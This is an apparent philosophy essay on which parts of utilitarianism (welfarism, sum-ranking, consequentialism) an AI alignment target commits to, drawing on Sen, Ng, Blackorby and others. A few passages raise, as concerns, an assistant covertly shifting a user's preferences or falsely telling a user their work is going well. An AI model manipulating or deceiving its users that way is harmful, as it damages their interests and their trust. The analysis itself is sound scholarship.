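# Welfarism, sum-ranking and consequentialism: which parts of utilitarianism an AI alignment target commits to

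## The three claims inside utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that an act is right when it produces at least as much total well-being as any alternative would, counting everyone's well-being equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed its classic form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In the late 1970s, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen separated it into three claims. Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well it goes for each person. Sum-ranking is the claim that one compares outcomes by adding up each person's well-being. Consequentialism is the claim that one should judge acts, rules and institutions only by how good their outcomes are. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

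Separating the three claims matters for artificial intelligence because developers have to choose an alignment target, meaning whatever they want a system to pursue or conform to. They may state it as an objective function, a written specification or a training signal. Critics often use the vocabulary of utilitarianism to make quite different complaints about such targets. *Two reasons for no utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls utilitarianism "the de facto model of alignment". A commenter correctly replies that people in the field talk about utility functions, which are something else. A utility function in that sense represents numerically what one agent pursues, and an agent can pursue things that do nobody any good.

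*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) objects to averaging people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this common training method, people compare a model's outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and they then train the model to score well on it. The paper argues that a single averaged objective systematically under-serves groups with minority preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to treating preferences as the basic material of value, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticises utility maximisation and rational choice theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) opposes objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. It argues that, under natural conditions, virtually any such objective leads a sufficiently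 capable agent to catastrophe. These objectives are appealing because a developer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

A developer could answer the complaint about averaging by giving more weight to the group that the model serves worst. That change would do nothing for someone who thinks preferences are the wrong material, or who fears any system that optimises outcomes. And some targets escape one of the objections from the start. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the usual goal for an assistant with a single user as maximising the satisfaction of that user's preferences. Such a target has nobody to average over. (Not everyone in the field regards utilitarianism as an accusation, either. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) openly adopts the sum of users' utilities and cites Harsanyi's theorem, a 1955 derivation of the sum from axioms about rational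 preference.)

### Sen's definitions

Understanding Sen's claims requires a few terms from economics. A utility is a number for how well an outcome goes for a person. Unless otherwise noted, it measures how far the outcome satisfies that person's preferences. A utility vector lists each person's utility in one outcome, so (5, 5, 5) describes three people who each have a utility of 5. Under the Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it, and two outcomes are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them. Economists call the second part Pareto indifference.

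In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford, Sen (1979) defined welfarism as the view that one can judge the goodness of a state of affairs entirely by the goodness of the utilities in it. On this view, two outcomes with the same utility vector are equally good, whatever else differs between them. The definition leaves open how utilities bear on goodness, so some versions also require goodness to increase with each person's utility. For example, a judge who cares only about narrow gaps between people would rank (2, 2, 2) above (9, 5, 2). This judge is a welfarist on the bare definition, because the ranking depends only on utilities, but not on the stricter one, because two people gain in the move from (2, 2, 2) to (9, 5, 2) and nobody loses.

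Sen observed that utilitarians go further than welfarists because they judge utilities by their sum-total. This extra step is sum-ranking, the claim that one utility vector is at least as good as another exactly when its total is at least as large. It follows that vectors with equal totals are equally good and that any two vectors can be compared. Sum-ranking also presupposes interpersonal comparisons, which are statements that one person's utility, or gain in utility, is larger than another's. Without them, nobody could say whether a gain of 4 for one person outweighs a loss of 3 for another.

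*Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (Sen, 1979) set out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism. Sen's 1987 book states all three claims compactly, in a passage that *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism* (Benicourt, 2008) quotes in order to attack it. The passage defines consequentialism as the requirement that every choice, whether of actions, institutions, motivations or rules, depend in the end on the goodness of the states of affairs that follow. This definition is broad enough to include a legislator who picks rules by their results and then wants citizens to obey them without calculating.

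Authors define welfarism and consequentialism differently. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, treats "welfarism" as another name for utilitarianism without sum-ranking. In the AI literature, the survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes consequentialism as the view that an action's moral value depends on the utility its effects create, which builds welfarism into the definition. In Sen's usage, a consequentialist may care about outcomes for reasons unrelated to utility, and a welfarist need not hold any view about how people should act.

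### How each claim discards information

In their edited volume *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) proposed reading a moral principle as a ban on using certain kinds of information. On their account, utilitarianism is a severe ban, and each of the three claims makes it stricter.

The facts about a group of n people include what they have promised one another, what they own and how they got it, whom they love, and what they are trying to do with their lives. To judge how good the group's situation is, a welfarist replaces all these facts with n numbers, one utility for each person. The sum-ranker then adds the numbers into a single total, which loses both who has which utility and how utility is distributed. Sen and Williams point out that dividing the total by the number of people to get an average restores none of this information.

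Welfarism and sum-ranking restrict the information used to judge outcomes, and consequentialism extends that restriction to judging acts. If an act is only as good as its outcome, and the outcome is only as good as its total welfare, then a judge who knows the total doesn't need to know who did what to whom. Sen and Williams compare the position of persons in this scheme to that of individual petrol tanks in an analysis of a country's petrol consumption.

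Promises, attachments and ambitions affect how well people's lives go, so a utilitarian who measures utilities properly will learn a good deal about them. The dispute is over whether such things count for anything beyond their effect on utility, and whether utility is the right measure of how much they count.

Every principle ignores some information, so discarding it is a fault only if the discarded facts matter morally, and a critic has to show that they do. In a passage that Benicourt quotes, Mill argued that moral rules conflict under every system, and that where several rules each claim independent authority there is "no common umpire" to decide between them. He thought a single standard provides one, even if it is hard to apply. Sen and Williams doubt that a rational agent needs such an umpire. They suggest that a person can hold several values that do not reduce to one another and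 still decide sensibly, and that anyone who insists on one criterion has to justify it. They allow that the case for general, explicable rules is stronger in public decisions than in private ones.

### Three tests

A small example shows how the three claims differ. Three people live in state A, with utilities (5, 5, 5). State B would give them (9, 5, 2). State C gives the same utilities as A, but someone in C has broken a promise, without leaving anyone worse off, all things considered. Finally, suppose an agent can either leave things at A or bring about B, but can bring about B only by lying.

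The **same-utilities test** compares two outcomes in which everyone has the same utility but some other fact differs. A and C are such a pair, so a welfarist must call them equally good. Anyone who thinks C is even slightly worse rejects welfarism.

The words "all things considered" are essential here because real broken promises usually hurt someone, which gives a utilitarian a reason to object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that the classic utilitarians held that breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on people, and that the past act of promising has no weight of its own. If utility measures preference satisfaction, a person who wants promises kept loses utility when one is broken, even if they never find out, so State C has to include some compensating gain. Whether a critic's complaint about a broken promise, a violated right or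 a false statement is about welfarism depends on whether it would still hold if nobody's utility had changed.

If utilities track preferences, all three people are indifferent between A and C, so a critic who still ranks A higher must reject Pareto indifference. Many people find this half of the Pareto principle harmless, but it is most of what is needed to derive welfarism, as the welfarism theorem of social choice theory makes precise.

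We can test whether someone accepts sum-ranking by comparing states that have the same total utility but distribute it differently. A has a total of 15. Taking one unit from the best-off person in B gives (8, 5, 2), which also totals 15. A sum-ranker must be indifferent between that state and A. Anyone who prefers A because it is more equal, or because its worst-off member has more, rejects sum-ranking.

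With the missing unit restored, B has a total of 16 and the sum-ranker prefers it to A. In *Equality of What?*, Sen objects to cases like this one, where even the smallest gain in the total outweighs the most blatant inequality. Other ways of scoring the vectors rank A higher. The product of the utilities is 125 in A and 90 in B, and the smallest utility is 5 in A and 2 in B. The sum, the product and the minimum are all social welfare functions, which are rules that give each utility vector a single score. All three use only utilities, so someone can object to B's inequality and still be a welfarist.

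The test moves utility, not money. A transfer from rich to poor that leaves total income unchanged will often raise total utility, because the money benefits the poorer person more. A utilitarian can favour the transfer for that reason alone. Someone who objects only that a system distributes money or computing time unequally can therefore still accept sum-ranking.

The same-outcome test checks for consequentialism by changing what an agent must do to reach an outcome while keeping the outcome's value fixed. For example, a judge may agree that outcome B is better than outcome A. In one case the agent can bring about B honestly, and in another only by lying, but the results are equally good. A consequentialist who recommends B in the first case must also recommend it in the second, so a judge who approves of the honest act but forbids the lie rejects consequentialism.

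Here too, a critic can seem to reject consequentialism while actually rejecting welfarism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a consequentialist may hold that false belief is bad in itself, in which case the lie makes the world worse and there is a reason to avoid it even when it causes no pain. The two objections lead to different choices when one lie now would prevent five equally serious lies by other people. Someone who wants as little deception in the world as possible would tell the lie, but someone who accepts an agent-relative constraint, a rule against lying oneself even to prevent more lies by others, would not.

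Either attitude could motivate a ban on deception in an AI system. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject aggregated human preferences as a target and want competence bounded by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If they mean that a system must not lie even when lying would lead to a better outcome, they reject consequentialism. A developer does not reject it by penalising false beliefs as one bad result among others, which the system may weigh against the benefits.

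The same-outcome test works only if everyone has to rank outcomes in the same way. Some philosophers argue that one can redescribe any plausible moral theory as a form of consequentialism if the value of an outcome can vary with the person choosing. My lying would then be worse from my standpoint than five lies by strangers, so refusing to lie would bring about the best outcome from my standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a long disagreement over whether the definition of "consequentialism" should require everyone to share one ranking. The arguments about constraints are the same under either definition, but anyone who lets rankings vary by standpoint has to state them as arguments about value.

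### Views that drop one claim

For each of the three claims, there is a view that includes the other two without it. If the claims could not be separated in this way, they would be of little use for sorting objections.

Utility maximin, the rule that ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, lacks only sum-ranking. Sen and Williams use it as their example of a welfarist consequentialism that does not add up utilities. Economists often attribute the rule to the philosopher John Rawls, though Sen remarked that Rawls himself did not. Rawls measured advantage by "social primary goods" rather than utility, so his own principle also fails the same-utilities test. Plain maximin also conflicts with the stricter definition of welfarism, since it treats (5, 5, 2) and (9, 5, 2) as equally good although one person gains and nobody loses. Leximin avoids this problem by comparing the worst-off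 first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on, which puts (9, 5, 2) ahead.

One view without welfarism scores each state by its total utility minus one point for each broken promise, which gives A 15 and C 14. Philosophers have proposed more ambitious versions. G. E. Moore's ideal utilitarianism counts beauty and knowledge as good in addition to pleasure, and under a "utilitarianism of rights" the best act is the one that minimises violations of certain rights. Moore's view is a less clear example than the simple formula because he also denied that the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its parts. Sum-ranking can still apply when utilities don't settle everything, because in Sen's 1987 wording it governs only how one assesses the utility information about a state, so someone can add up the utilities and then weigh other things alongside them.

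Dropping only consequentialism leaves an agent who ranks outcomes by total utility but refuses to lie to raise the total. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for an AI agent along these lines. The constitution defines right action as conforming to moral norms rather than producing good consequences, lets agents pursue personal projects even when another act would do more good, and forbids breaking a constraint to prevent similar or greater violations by others. These provisions describe what the agent may do, so a developer could combine them with almost any view of which outcomes are best, including the utilitarian one.

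The table applies each view to the three states, for an agent who can stay at A honestly or reach B by lying.

| View | A compared with C | A compared with B | Lie to reach B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | equal (15 and 15) | B better (16 to 15) | yes |
| Utility maximin | equal (5 and 5) | A better (5 to 2) | no |
| Total utility minus 1 for each broken promise | A better (15 to 14) | B better (16 to 15) | yes |
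| Total utility with a ban on lying | equal (15 and 15) | B better (16 to 15) | no |

Two of these agents stay at A, for unrelated reasons. The maximin agent thinks B is worse, whereas the agent with the ban thinks B is better but will not lie to reach it. An observer who saw only this choice could not tell them apart. If the lie led to (9, 6, 6) instead, the maximin agent would lie, because the smallest utility would rise from 5 to 6, while the other agent would still refuse. If there were an honest route to B, the agent with the ban would take it and the maximin agent would stay at A. So if a system "does not behave like a utilitarian" in some scenario, we can infer rather little about which claim its target omits until somebody varies the scenario.

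How often such differences matter in practice is debatable. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, a chapter on the website utilitarianism.net, surveys consequentialist views that weigh people's interests differently or count goods besides well-being, and holds that their practical implications are broadly similar to those of utilitarianism. That may well be right for a person deciding where to give money, since nearly all of these views favour relieving severe suffering cheaply. It is less convincing when one outcome has the higher total and the other has the higher minimum, as with A and B. The claim also covers only consequentialist views.

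### The complaint that Sen misreads utilitarianism

Benicourt argues, partly on historical grounds, that Sen criticises a caricature. Sen distinguished a classical utilitarianism, in which utility is pleasure or happiness, from a modern one in which it is the fulfilment of desire, and traced the modern version back to Sidgwick. But Benicourt quotes Sidgwick's definition of right conduct as whatever produces "the greatest amount of happiness on the whole", and passages in which Sidgwick explains happiness as a surplus of pleasure over pain. Bentham and Mill say much the same. On this evidence, Benicourt is right that Sidgwick held the classical view of utility.

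The correction doesn't affect the three claims, because none of them depends on what utility measures. Sidgwick's definition contains all three. Under it, the rightness of conduct depends on its results, the value of those results depends only on happiness, and the right conduct produces the greatest amount of happiness overall.

Benicourt's other charge bears more directly on welfarism. Sen wrote that utilitarians attach no intrinsic importance to rights and freedoms. Benicourt replies that they do, citing Mill's remark that "all restraint, quâ restraint, is an evil", and argues that the pleasure of speaking freely is a part of happiness as well as a means to it. But Benicourt calls a freedom intrinsically valuable if exercising it is itself pleasant, whereas Sen means that it counts even when everyone's utility stays the same. If a freedom matters because people enjoy it, its value is already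 counted in their utilities, so someone who defends it on that ground is still a welfarist. Benicourt shows that the classical utilitarians valued freedom more than Sen's phrasing suggests, but not that they valued it in a way welfarism excludes.

Three claims may also be too few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides classic utilitarianism into eleven, most pairs of which are logically independent. It separates actual from expected consequences, and the effects of an act from the effects of a rule that covers it. It also has separate entries for hedonism (the claim that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad) and for the requirement to choose the best option rather than a satisfactory one. Sen's division is coarser, and a critic who objects to a system gambling on unlikely benefits, for instance, needs one of the finer distinctions. Even specialists have reached little agreement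 on which features are essential. The London Review of Books' *Human Welfare*, a review of the Sen and Williams volume, complained that many contributors assumed utilitarianism was distinctive while apparently disagreeing about what made it so.

Benicourt's historical point matters in practice because the choice between happiness and preference changes the numbers in the vector. Suppose the agent lies to reach B and nobody ever finds out. If utility is happiness, the deception by itself doesn't lower the three people's utility. But if utility is preference satisfaction, and they would rather not be deceived, it lowers utility for each of them, and the lie may no longer lead to (9, 5, 2).

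## Welfarism: judging outcomes only by people's utilities

Whether the numbers in a utility vector measure happiness or preference satisfaction, a welfarist needs nothing else to compare two outcomes. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, state the idea formally. They start from an information profile, which gives each person's utility in every available outcome along with any other fact that might matter, such as whether the press is free or who works hard. A method of evaluation takes a profile and ranks the outcomes in it. The method is welfarist if there is a single ordering R of utility vectors such that, in every profile and for any two outcomes x and y,

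x is at least as good as y exactly when U(x) R U(y),

where U(x) is the utility vector of x. Because the same ordering has to serve in every profile, a welfarist who has decided how (5, 5, 5) compares with (9, 5, 2) has decided it for hospitals, schools and video games alike, whatever anyone promised or deserved.

The definition doesn't specify which ordering to use. Outcomes can be ranked by the sum of utilities, by the lowest utility, or by a rule that counts one named person's utility twice. An assistant that maximises only its user's utility also qualifies, because it gives everyone else's utility a weight of zero. Blackorby and colleagues rule out favouritism by adding an anonymity condition, which requires the ranking to stay the same if two people swap their utilities and all the personal facts about them. The ranking can still favour someone for working hard, but not for being a particular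 person.

### The welfarism theorem

Few developers would write "only utilities matter" into a specification. They can commit themselves to it anyway by accepting three conditions that sound more modest:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The method ranks outcomes for every possible combination of utilities and other facts.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The ranking of two outcomes depends only on the utilities and other facts in those two outcomes.
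- **Pareto indifference.** If everyone has the same utility in two outcomes, the two are equally good.

The first two conditions allow a ranking to depend on promises and rights, since independence lets any fact about the two outcomes being compared count. But the welfarism theorem shows that, with at least three outcomes to rank, only a welfarist method satisfies all three conditions.

We can see why by trying to build an exception. Suppose a developer thinks that B, with utilities (9, 5, 2), is better than A, with (5, 5, 5). The developer also thinks that A is better if B involves a broken promise, even when B's utilities are unchanged. Now add a third outcome, D, and consider four situations, with A the same in all of them.

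| Situation | Outcome B | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 5, 2), promise kept | anything |
| 2 | (9, 5, 2), promise kept | (9, 5, 2), promise broken |
| 3 | (9, 5, 2), promise broken | (9, 5, 2), promise broken |
| 4 | (9, 5, 2), promise broken | anything |

Unrestricted domain means that the method has to handle all four.

1. In situation 1, B is better than A, by the developer's own judgement.
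2. A and B are the same in situation 2, so by independence B is still better than A. B and D have equal utilities, so Pareto indifference makes them equally good, and D must also be better than A.
3. A and D are the same in situation 3, so D is still better than A. B and D again have equal utilities, so B is better than A as well.
4. A and B are the same in situation 4, so B is better than A there too.

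Situation 4 is the one in which the developer wanted A to rank higher, so the broken promise cannot change the ranking as it was supposed to. The same argument works for facts about A, and a similar one shows that it doesn't matter which outcome has which utility vector. The ranking of any two outcomes therefore depends only on their two utility vectors, as welfarism claims.

A developer who dislikes this conclusion has to give up one of the conditions. They could restrict the domain by arguing that some combinations never occur, perhaps because broken promises always hurt somebody. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) reply in *Multi-Profile Welfarism* that we consider many profiles to investigate how a method behaves, so unlikely ones should be included. That seems right for a general-purpose assistant, whose developer cannot list in advance the situations it will meet. If there is only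 one profile and no two outcomes in it have the same utilities, Pareto indifference never applies. A method could then rank outcomes entirely by facts other than utilities and still satisfy the formal definition, so a system's rankings in a single situation may reveal little about whether its target is welfarist.

Blackorby and colleagues find it hard to defend giving up independence, because the ranking of two outcomes could then reverse although nothing about either had changed. That leaves rejecting Pareto indifference, the condition that excludes the promise. They support this condition with the philosopher Robert Goodin's principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise, they argue, we risk recommending "empty gestures" that benefit nobody and may harm some people. This argument is strong when the gesture does harm, but weaker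 against someone who would merely like a promise kept when keeping it makes nobody worse off.

Blackorby and colleagues also concede that their axioms would lose much of their appeal unless the utility numbers measure well-being in a sense that covers every aspect of a good life.

### Preferences, happiness and choices

Ng distinguishes preference welfarism, on which the goodness of an outcome depends on how far it satisfies people's preferences, from welfare welfarism, on which it depends on how happy they are. The two are equivalent for anyone who wants only their own happiness and knows how to get it. Ng gives three reasons why they differ for other people. The first is ignorance. The second is concern for others, as when a citizen volunteers for a fatal mission despite expecting that they would be fairly happy living under occupation. The third is irrationality, as when someone keeps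 watching television while admitting that they would be better off getting up.

Ng thinks happiness should count in all three cases, and Ng's argument involves concern for others. Suppose Ann values Ben's happiness half as much as her own, while Ben values only his own. Adding up their preference satisfaction gives Ann's happiness plus one and a half times Ben's. A system using this sum to hand out one benefit would favour Ben because Ann is generous. Ng argues that if everyone's happiness already counts in full, Ann would not want her partial concern for Ben to count as well.

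A target that only fits numbers to people's choices belongs to neither version, because those numbers are only predictions until somebody adds a view about value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the usual model, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)). U(c) is the option's expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks options with higher utility. If we reverse the signs of both β and U, every probability stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether someone pursues their preferences or consistently acts against them, so the developer has to assume the former.

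The assumption is often shaky. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. Even with perfect data, a developer would still have to rely on the claim that satisfying a preference makes an outcome better. Sen and Williams point out that "whatever is most valuable" is a sensible answer to the question of what to choose, but "whatever I would choose" is a nearly empty answer when the question is what is valuable.

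These targets treat an ill-informed preference differently. Suppose a person with kidney disease keeps asking a shopping assistant for a potassium-based salt substitute, believing it is the healthy option, when it is dangerous for them.

- **A target that reads choices** treats each purchase as evidence that the person values the product, so the assistant offers more of it.
- **Preference welfarism with actual preferences** gives an ambiguous answer, because the person wants both the product and good health. The developer has to say whether the target covers requests or the results that people hope to get from them.
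- **Preference welfarism with informed preferences** asks what the person would want if they knew the risk, and the assistant stops recommending the product.
- **Welfare welfarism** asks which purchase leads to the happier life, and here it gives the same answer.

The last two differ when a well-informed person wants something that will make them less happy. If someone knowingly gives up a comfortable retirement to nurse a relative, a target based on informed preferences counts that choice in favour of helping them. Under welfare welfarism, their loss of happiness counts against helping them, and the relative's gain has to make up for it.

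The assistant could still explain the danger and leave the decision to the customer, and Ng would often favour that. Ng accepts that respecting mistaken preferences may be best in practice, because overriding them encourages illiberal policies. Ng would even go along with a person who insists on an irrational preference after some attempt at persuasion. But where the mistake is plain, Ng defers because this produces more happiness in the long run. That reason would be much weaker for a system that could steer one person covertly, with no wider effects.

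Informed preferences raise a different difficulty. Sen and Williams note that a person's "true" preference need not be one they actually have, so a policy could satisfy everyone's true preferences and leave everyone dissatisfied, even though the approach originally appealed because it gave people what they want. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Sen and Williams think this exclusion expresses a moral view and does not simply correct a mistake. They add that somebody has to find out what people's true preferences are, and that any institution set up to do so will change those preferences in the process. An assistant that talks to its user every day can similarly change the preferences it is trying to learn.

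### Objections that apply even to one person

People adjust their wishes to what they can get. Blackorby and colleagues quote Sen's 1987 remark that people in hopeless circumstances may only have "the courage to desire little". Sen's lecture on equality describes a severely disabled person who is no worse off than others in utility, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition or has learned to expect little. A welfarist, who judges by utility alone, sees no disadvantage here, but Sen thinks there plainly is one and that the person's needs still have a claim on us.

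This objection doesn't depend on adding up utilities or on there being a second person, so it applies in full to an assistant with one user. It also affects both of Ng's versions, since low expectations can make someone content as well as undemanding. An assistant could exploit this effect, because teaching a user to want less is sometimes easier than getting them what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that a system optimising for a person's current preferences may shift or manipulate those preferences in undesirable ways.

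Blackorby and colleagues answer that welfarists should measure well-being by what a person would prefer if fully informed and, possibly, autonomous. I doubt that information is enough. Someone who grew up under an oppressive regime may know all about life elsewhere and still not want it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly argues that when preferences change by adaptation rather than learning, the later ones need not be better informed than the earlier ones. Welfarists must therefore rely mostly on the autonomy condition to exclude adapted preferences. To apply it, a developer must decide which circumstances undermine autonomy, which requires a judgement about a person's situation that cannot be inferred from their reported satisfaction.

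Sen also objects that the facts behind a utility can matter even when the utility is accurate. He suggests that a judgement of someone's well-being might consider whether they are hungry, cold or oppressed, as well as their pleasures and desires. Any such judgement departs from welfarism. Two users might be equally happy with how their work is going, one because it is going well and the other because an assistant keeps falsely saying so. If utility is happiness, a welfarist must call their situations equally good. If utility is preference satisfaction, the deception counts, but only as much as the user would mind it.

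Sen and Williams separate two roles for utility. It could be a condition for having any value, so that nothing is valuable unless somebody wants or enjoys it, or it could be the measure of how valuable a thing is. Welfarism requires the second role. Someone who accepts only the first can say that honesty matters because people want it, and that it matters more than the strength of their desire would suggest. Sen and Williams admit that this view has the odd consequence that something can be highly valuable while a trace of desire for it remains, and worthless once the trace is gone.

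The distinction exposes a gap in Ng's main argument for welfarism, which has three steps:

1. In a world with no conscious beings, nothing is of any moral consequence.
2. The same holds in a world whose beings are conscious but cannot feel happy or miserable.
3. So in a world with beings who can feel, whatever is of moral consequence is so ultimately because of its effects on their feelings.

Many people would accept the first two steps, but these show at most that feelings are necessary for anything to matter. A critic can agree that promises would be pointless among beings who felt nothing, and still hold that promises among beings like us matter beyond their effects on happiness. Ng says no morally relevant difference between the worlds would allow this, but the presence of feeling beings looks like such a difference.

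Ng also argues that critics confuse useful rules with ultimate values. For instance, Ng says we value knowledge because it usually makes us happier and because we evolved to be curious. Ng imagines two peoples on planets light years apart, one prosperous and one poor, who can neither help nor learn from each other. If each discovered the other, both would become miserable, and Ng concludes that the discovery would be bad. A critic who thinks that knowledge has some value of its own can agree, because the misery may outweigh it. The two disagree only when the loss of happiness is tiny, and in that case Ng simply reports finding the discovery undesirable, while people who would rather know will report the opposite.

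Sen's hardest case involves two people and doesn't require adding their utilities. In x, a poor and hungry person has a utility of 40 and a rich person has 100. In y, the rich person has given the poor one some food, and their utilities are 70 for the poor person and 80 for the rich one. In z, there is no transfer, but the poor person, a sadist, tortures the rich one, and each has the same utility as in y. By Pareto indifference, y and z are equally good, so anyone who thinks the gift of food improves on x must think the torture does too.

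Blackorby and colleagues reply that our horror at torture rests on beliefs about what it does to people. The example asks us to suppose that torturing someone can replace a decent meal, that being tortured is no worse than losing some food, and that permitting it has no further bad effects. They are right that intuitions about such a strange case may be unreliable. But they cannot dismiss the case as unrealistic, because their theorem requires a method that ranks outcomes in every possible profile. Ng says that ultimate principles must hold in all conceivable circumstances and that hypothetical counterexamples are fair. So the welfarist has to say that, in the case as described, the torture is as good as the gift.

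### The Paretian liberal

Most critics of welfarism would drop Pareto indifference but keep the other half of the Pareto principle, that an outcome is better if everyone prefers it. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even this half conflicts with a very small amount of personal liberty. He gave the example of whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which should be up to you even if most of the community has a preference about it.

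Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Prude: nobody reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads.
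- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, nobody reads.

Now suppose that each person decides about his own reading.

1. "Nobody reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude does, and he prefers the former. So it is better that nobody reads than that Prude does.
2. "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd does, and he prefers to read. So it is better that Lewd reads than that nobody does.
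3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". So, by the Pareto principle, it is better that Prude reads than that Lewd does.

Prude's reading is better than Lewd's, which is better than nobody's, which is better than Prude's. This ranking is circular, so whichever outcome we choose, another is better. In general, no rule that works for every set of preferences can both respect unanimous preferences and give even two people each the final say over one pair of outcomes.

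The derivation doesn't involve adding up utilities or comparing them between people, so a target that replaces the sum with the minimum has the same problem. The problem arises because welfarism ignores everything about the outcomes except people's utilities. If the three outcomes were colours for a shared hallway, Prude and Lewd could rank them just as they rank the outcomes involving the book, but neither would have a private say over the colour. Someone who saw only the utilities could not distinguish the two cases.

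The same conflict can arise when two people share one assistant. Suppose Priya and Luis live together and share a subscription that can deliver a gossip newsletter to at most one inbox. Their assistant follows two rules. When two outcomes differ only in whether one person gets the newsletter, that person decides between them, and the assistant never picks an outcome if both people would prefer another. Priya wants nobody to get the newsletter, but would rather get it herself than have Luis get it and repeat it at dinner. Luis would most like Priya to get it, then himself, then nobody. If the assistant sends it to Priya, it overrides her about her own inbox. If it sends it to nobody, it overrides Luis about his. If it sends it to Luis, it breaks the second rule, because both would prefer that Priya get it.

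Giving Priya and Luis an assistant each does not remove the problem. Priya's would decline the newsletter and Luis's would accept it. This respects each person's choice about their own inbox, but both would prefer that Priya take the newsletter and Luis go without. They could agree to that without anyone being overridden. But Priya would want to unsubscribe the next morning, so an assistant would have to police her inbox to enforce the deal.

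Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to RLHF and concludes that any agent trained this way "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". That claim is too strong, because the theorem shows only that no rule succeeds for every set of preferences, and many sets create no conflict. If Priya and Luis each cared only about their own inbox, the assistant could follow both rules. Mishra's own example, in which two people rank three statements about a political party, produces no cycle, because the same person has the final say over both of the pairs treated as private.

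Blackorby and colleagues use this feature of the theorem to defend welfarism. In their version, one friend wants to see a violent film and the other does not. Giving each the final say about their own attendance creates a conflict only when each cares a good deal about the other's choice. They argue that we usually justify rights by saying that a decision affects the right-holder much more than anyone else, and that the right should lapse where this isn't true, which removes the paradox.

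The drawback is that my right to sleep on my belly weakens as my neighbours grow more interested in how I sleep, which is just when I need it. Welfare welfarism reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If Prude disapproves of Lewd's reading but is no less happy for it, Ng would ignore the disapproval. If the reading makes Prude miserable, the misery counts like any other. Sen and Williams draw the opposite conclusion from the paradox. They argue that if rights matter, Prude's desire about what Lewd reads, however strong, may deserve less weight than his desire about what he reads himself, and the Pareto principle is wrong to ignore the difference.

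Ng replies that nobody can believe in rights independent of welfare once they consider what such rights can lead to. Suppose the Devil offers each person ten more years of life in exchange for becoming sterile. If everyone has a right to make such contracts and everyone accepts, humanity dies out within about a century. Ng argues that a person who would suspend the right here cannot consistently call it independent of welfare. That follows only if the right is absolute, because someone can think that a right has weight of its own and that the extinction of humanity outweighs it.

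Ng makes a better argument by asking how to decide when rights conflict. In Ng's example, a Melbourne radio station sacked a broadcaster for racist remarks while acknowledging the principle of free speech. Judging by damage to welfare at least gives a consistent answer to how much racism free speech should protect. Someone who holds that free speech and equal respect both matter in themselves still has to explain how to weigh them against each other.

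### Overriding what everyone prefers

Sen's theorem concerns a few rights. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argued that anyone who gives independent weight to anything besides utilities, not just rights but also considerations such as desert, fairness or fitting punishment, will sometimes prefer an outcome that everyone thinks is worse.

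The proof starts with a method that gives each outcome a score but is not welfarist. Such a method gives different scores to at least two outcomes with the same utilities. If everyone in the lower-scoring outcome gets a very small amount of some good that they all want, everyone prefers the improved outcome to the other one. But if the score varies continuously with the amount of the good, a small enough improvement won't close the gap in scores, so the method still ranks the other outcome higher.

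For example, the earlier rule that takes one point off total utility for each broken promise gives 15 to state A and 14 to state C, which differs from A only in that someone broke a promise. If everyone's utility in C rises from 5 to 5.1, C's score becomes 14.3. All three people now prefer C to A, including the person to whom the promise was made, but the rule still ranks C lower.

The proof does not cover one kind of non-welfarist method. A developer could rank outcomes by total utility and count broken promises only to break ties. This rule never goes against a unanimous preference, because an outcome that everyone prefers has a higher total. The proof doesn't apply because the rule isn't continuous. The smallest gain in utility outweighs any number of broken promises, which few people who care about promises would accept.

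The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden and the legal scholar Howard Chang objected that this result does not cover everything social choice theorists mean by welfarism. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) reply by separating two requirements. The first is that decisions within a given society depend only on its members' utilities. The second is that every society use the same rule, or at least that differences between their rules not reflect non-welfare facts. They agree that their proof establishes only the first without further assumptions, but say that this was all they wanted, since ordinary ideas of fairness already violate it. A company that maximises total utility in one country and the utility of the worst-off person in another, because the two have different traditions, would meet the first requirement and fail the second. Whether its target is welfarist therefore depends on whether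 the definition includes the second requirement.

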